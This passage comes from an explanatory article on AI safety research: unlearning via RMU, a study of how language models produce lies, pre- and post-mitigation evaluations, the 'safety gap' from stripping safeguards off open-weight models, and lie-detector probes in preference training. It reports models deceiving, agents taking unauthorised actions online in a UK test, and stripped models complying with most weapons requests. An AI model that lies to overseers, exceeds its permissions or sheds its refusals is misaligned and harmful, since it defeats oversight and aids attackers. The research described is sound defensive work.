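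Unlike steering, which needs a direction that represents something, RMU deliberately uses one with no meaning. A later analysis, *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, shows mathematically that using such a direction lowers the model's confidence in its next token, so the model gives wrong or nonsensical answers.

The group applied RMU to biology and cybersecurity but not to chemistry, because it was unsure that the benefits would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. Each question has four choices, so guessing gives 25 percent. MMLU is a widely used test of general knowledge.

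| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Earlier methods had a much worse trade-off. The one that removed the most biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B still left the model with 43.8 percent accuracy on biology questions, and it lowered the model's MMLU score by about seven points.

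The MMLU average dropped only slightly, but scores in some subjects fell further. The models kept most of their college biology and college computer science, but lost introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. This happened partly because the ordinary text used in training came from Wikipedia articles on unrelated subjects, which contain no information about which parts of virology to keep. The group had collected harmless texts on the same subjects to fill this gap, but RMU worked less well with them because the model relearned what it was supposed to forget. As a partial remedy, the group suggested that companies give approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, access to the original model.

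Later work, including *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, has questioned how durable unlearning is. Li and colleagues designed RMU mainly for models that a company keeps on its own computers, and left part of the problem of open-weight models to future research. Researchers still use both WMDP and RMU for comparison. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) tests a newer method on WMDP and reports that it removes more knowledge than RMU does on two models, with slightly higher MMLU scores.

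### How a model produces a lie

The study of lying came out of the PIBBSS affiliation, according to Dombrowski and Corlouer's summary on LessWrong. They presented it at a workshop of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. They started from research suggesting that people find lying harder than telling the truth, since it takes longer and involves brain regions linked to planning and self-control. A language model does the same amount of computation for every token, so timing it would not show whether it was lying. Dombrowski and Corlouer therefore asked whether the computation itself looks different when the model lies.

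The pair counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the model could give the right one when told to be truthful, which excludes errors from ignorance. The model had to complete statements, in one case with "Paris" if it was telling the truth and "Rome" if it was lying. They kept the statements that the model could complete both ways and examined the activations at the last token before the answer.

To interpret these, they used a technique called the logit lens. A language model's final step converts the last layer's activations into a probability for every possible next token. The logit lens applies that step to earlier layers as well, which gives a provisional prediction p at each layer. The pair then followed three quantities through the layers:

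- The probability of the token that the model finally chose.
- The entropy of the prediction, −Σ p log p, which is low when one token dominates and high when many are in the running. With two candidates at 50 percent each it is 1 bit, and at 90 and 10 percent it is about 0.47 bits.
- The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the layer's prediction and the final one, which measures how different they are and is zero when they match.

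When Zephyr-7B told the truth, the probability of the chosen token rose in earlier layers and ended higher than when it lied. Entropy was lower from the middle layers onwards, and the provisional prediction approached the final one sooner. Two Llama chat models gave similar results, as did different wordings of the instructions. The difference was larger on statements about cities and much smaller on a set of trivia questions, where the models were often unsure of the truth.

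Dombrowski and Corlouer point out that there is usually one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model's prediction would be more spread out for a lie even if lying took no more effort. Questions with only one possible false answer, such as yes-or-no questions, would help test whether lying does take more effort. The study is also exploratory and compares medians and quartiles without formal statistical tests.

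Later researchers have intervened in the process instead of only observing it. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) found that larger models are better at lying. In experiments reported on its project site, information about a question's subject passed to some placeholder tokens at around layer 10, and the last token before the answer drew on them at around layer 13. Blocking the first transfer made the model much worse at lying. This is stronger evidence about how a model produces a lie than a difference in entropy, because it shows that lying depends on a particular step.

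## Work at FAR.AI, 2025 and 2026

Dombrowski's two 2025 papers at FAR.AI are about models that contain dangerous knowledge but are trained to refuse requests for it. Developers use this approach more often than unlearning.

### Testing with and without safeguards

In the March 2025 position paper *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and two colleagues argued that companies should test their most capable models before and after applying safety mitigations and report both results. The paper is the clearest statement on public policy under Dombrowski's name.

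A pre-mitigation evaluation tests the model without safeguards, when it answers anything it can. This estimates the worst that could happen if someone got past the safeguards or stole the model. A post-mitigation evaluation tests the version customers use and measures how often it still helps with dangerous requests.

Two models that refuse every dangerous request in a post-mitigation evaluation get identical results, even if only one has enough chemistry knowledge to help a poisoner. A new jailbreak would make only that model dangerous. A pre-mitigation evaluation would reveal this difference, but it couldn't distinguish between two models with equal knowledge if one reliably refuses and the other helps half the time.

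The group worked through the four possible combinations of results:

| Dangerous capabilities without safeguards | Refusals with safeguards | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No | Strong | Probably safe to release, even as an open-weight model |
| No | Weak | Perhaps safe for now, but later models will need better safeguards |
| Yes | Strong | Perhaps safe if the company keeps the weights to itself and guards them well |
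| Yes | Weak | Not fit for any release until the safeguards improve |

Weak refusals in a harmless model do no damage, but they are an early warning if the company plans to protect its next model the same way.

When the group surveyed company reports in early 2025, OpenAI's report on its o1 model stood out for comparing the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation versions in detail. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but did not report how often it refused, or any results with the safeguards on. Google had tested only the post-mitigation version of Gemini 1.5, and said that refusals had become more frequent but gave no rates. Meta wrote one sentence about Llama 3.1 and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and did not make clear which version it had tested. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model had no safety evaluation. Outside evaluators, including the UK's AI Safety Institute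 (now the AI Security Institute), mostly tested post-mitigation versions, possibly because they had no access to pre-mitigation ones.

The group then compared four models itself. It had no pre-mitigation versions either, so it estimated the models' knowledge from the roughly 400 chemistry questions in WMDP, which are harmless enough that the released models almost never refuse them. To measure compliance, the group had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. An automated grader decided whether each reply was a refusal. The approximate results were:

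| Model | Correct on chemistry questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had about the same level of chemistry knowledge, so a test of knowledge alone would not have distinguished them. If the threshold for dangerous knowledge is 60 percent, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any release, while o1 could be offered on OpenAI's own servers as long as OpenAI protected the weights. The other two models might have been safe even with open weights. If the threshold is 80 percent, all four models were acceptable, and GPT-4o's tendency to help was a problem for its successors.

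The test had only 39 requests, so 50 percent is about 20 requests and 10 to 15 percent is four to six. That is enough to set GPT-4o apart but not to rank the other three models. The results also depend heavily on the choice of limit, and the group had no particular reason to prefer 60 percent over 80. One chemistry test is weak evidence that a model may be safe for open release. The group itself presented the figures as an illustration of the method, not as verdicts on the models.

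### The policy proposals and objections to them

Bowen and colleagues recommended that companies report what a model can do without safeguards, how reliably it refuses requests with them in place, and how well the safeguards resist attempts to bypass them. They also wanted a common definition of a pre-mitigation model, since terms like "low-refusal" and "without guardrails" have no standard meaning. In one Meta study, models described as having no guardrails still refused some requests.

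They went further on government access, wanting the law to require companies to give government agencies concerned with AI safety access to their models, including versions without safeguards, so that the agencies could check the companies' claims. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act already gave authorities some power to evaluate general-purpose models. Under the second draft of the EU's code of practice, companies were to compare a model's risks with and without safeguards. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, had no explicit requirement of this kind.

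The proposal carries security risks. Some companies train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so they would have to make a version without safeguards just for the test, and someone might steal it. People with bad intentions could also use detailed results to find out which model is most worth attacking.

The group responds to the second problem by proposing that companies need only say publicly whether a model has crossed a set threshold. They can give the details in confidence to a government institute, which then publishes a summary. That seems a reasonable compromise. The group's response to the risk of theft is weaker. It recommends good security and restricted access, but the same paper describes pre-mitigation weights as prime targets for criminals, and government testing would give more people access to the model. The extra risk is smaller for companies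 that already keep pre-mitigation versions for research.

Another objection is that testing whether a model refuses to help with a weapon seems pointless if a convincing test has already shown that it cannot help even when it tries. The group replies that the refusal test helps companies and governments prepare for more capable models. This is a good reason to run the test, but a weaker reason to require it by law when everyone agrees that the model is harmless.

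Government testers have since worked with some safeguards off. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported in August 2026 that agents running on the two companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online in a UK evaluation. According to CraftedSignal's security alert *Autonomous Deceptive Behavior in Frontier AI Models* (2026), the AI Security Institute ran these tests with the safety classifiers disabled. This is closer to what Bowen and colleagues wanted, but it is not a pre-mitigation evaluation, because classifiers are separate filters and disabling them does not undo a model's own training to refuse.

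### Measuring the safety gap

Outsiders need a company's cooperation to test a closed model without safeguards, but they can test an open-weight model this way on their own. The March paper included a small trial on Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models. Removing the safeguards from the 8-billion-parameter version reduced its refusal rate on the 39 chemistry requests from 80 to 8 percent. Its score on the multiple-choice questions fell only slightly, from 54 to 52 percent.

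In July 2025, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues followed this up with *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, which presents free software for measuring the effect and a study of ten models. The paper has the same four authors, with Dombrowski first. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as its ability to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference between this capability with and without safeguards.

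Measuring it directly would take a set of realistic dangerous requests with answers written by experts. The group knew of no such set, and publishing one would be dangerous. It therefore measured two things separately and multiplied them:

effective dangerous capability ≈ accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of WMDP questions that the model gets right. The software takes whichever of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability, so it gets an answer even if the model would have refused. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model goes along with. Existing collections of such requests mostly covered ordinary crime, so the group generated a new one with 283 requests about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks. It published the requests without answers.

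The study covered five Llama 3 models, with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and five of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 7, 32 and 72 billion. In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55 percent for the smallest model to about 85 percent for the largest. Removing the safeguards did not significantly change this accuracy, but it raised compliance with dangerous biology requests from under 5 percent in most of the original models to up to 95 percent.

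To see what this does to the product, suppose that compliance is 5 percent with safeguards and 95 percent without them, whatever the size of the model:

| | Smallest model (accuracy 0.55) | Largest model (accuracy 0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| With safeguards | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Without safeguards | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Safety gap | 0.49 | 0.77 |

The measured results followed this pattern. Most of the original models scored below 0.05 at every size, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 scored higher because it complied more often to begin with. Without safeguards, effective dangerous capability grew with size, and so did the gap. The Qwen models and the other two subjects gave similar results. A developer that tested only the finished product would therefore see a low, nearly constant score even as the model's underlying dangerous capability grew with size.

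A model that never refused and guessed every answer would still score 0.25. The product is also accurate only if a model is as good at carrying out dangerous requests as it is at answering multiple-choice questions, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that it may overestimate the danger.

The chemistry trial in the March paper suggests that the overestimate could be large. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama without safeguards, multiplying accuracy by compliance gives about 0.48. But when the group graded the model's written answers to the 39 requests, only about six (0.15) were correct. The number of correct answers tended to rise with model size, from about two for the smallest model to six and nine for two models with 70 billion parameters. That fits the main finding, but the counts are tiny and the group trusted this grading less than the multiple-choice scores. There is therefore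 better evidence that larger models are more dangerous without safeguards than there is for how dangerous any one of them is.

A model that loses its safeguards may also lose some of its general ability. The group checked for this with 100 harmless trivia questions. Answer quality fell by 10 to 30 percentage points in some cases, with smaller losses in larger models, and hardly changed in others. Measuring only multiple-choice accuracy would have missed these losses.

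The models in the study had fairly simple safeguards, mainly training to refuse. Other researchers have proposed safeguards meant to survive tampering. The group did not test any of these, but notes that later work found them relatively brittle. Removing ordinary safeguards leaves a model's knowledge intact, so closing the gap would take either tamper-resistant safeguards or unlearning that lasts.

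The gap matters more as open-weight models get better. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January 2026. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the lag was about three months in early December.

### Lie detectors in training

The 2025 papers are about people misusing models. Bowen and colleagues acknowledged that capability tests reveal less about a model that is itself deceptive, and Dombrowski's next paper, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), took up that problem. It studied training in which reviewers choose the better of two answers. A reviewer who falls for a plausible lie rewards the model for lying, so the group used a deception probe to pick out suspicious answers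 for a more reliable and more expensive reviewer. With the probe set to catch 99 percent of lies, undetected deception fell from 34 percent in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14 percent in one with 405 billion. False alarms rose sharply when the probe's training data did not match the task. At a 90 percent detection rate, a well-matched probe flagged 1.9 percent of honest answers from Qwen models, while a poorly matched one flagged 43 to 67 percent.

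In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) also found that detectors worked better on more capable models when those models were told to lie. They found that detectors that read activations did much worse on models that had acquired hidden beliefs in training, and concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

Dombrowski is listed second of five authors on the lie-detector paper but shares first authorship with Oskar Hollinsworth. A note in the paper credits Dombrowski with running most of the experiments and building the core training software, the evaluation framework and the detector module. Hollinsworth led the writing and the scaling up to the largest model, and Cundy had devised the original method.
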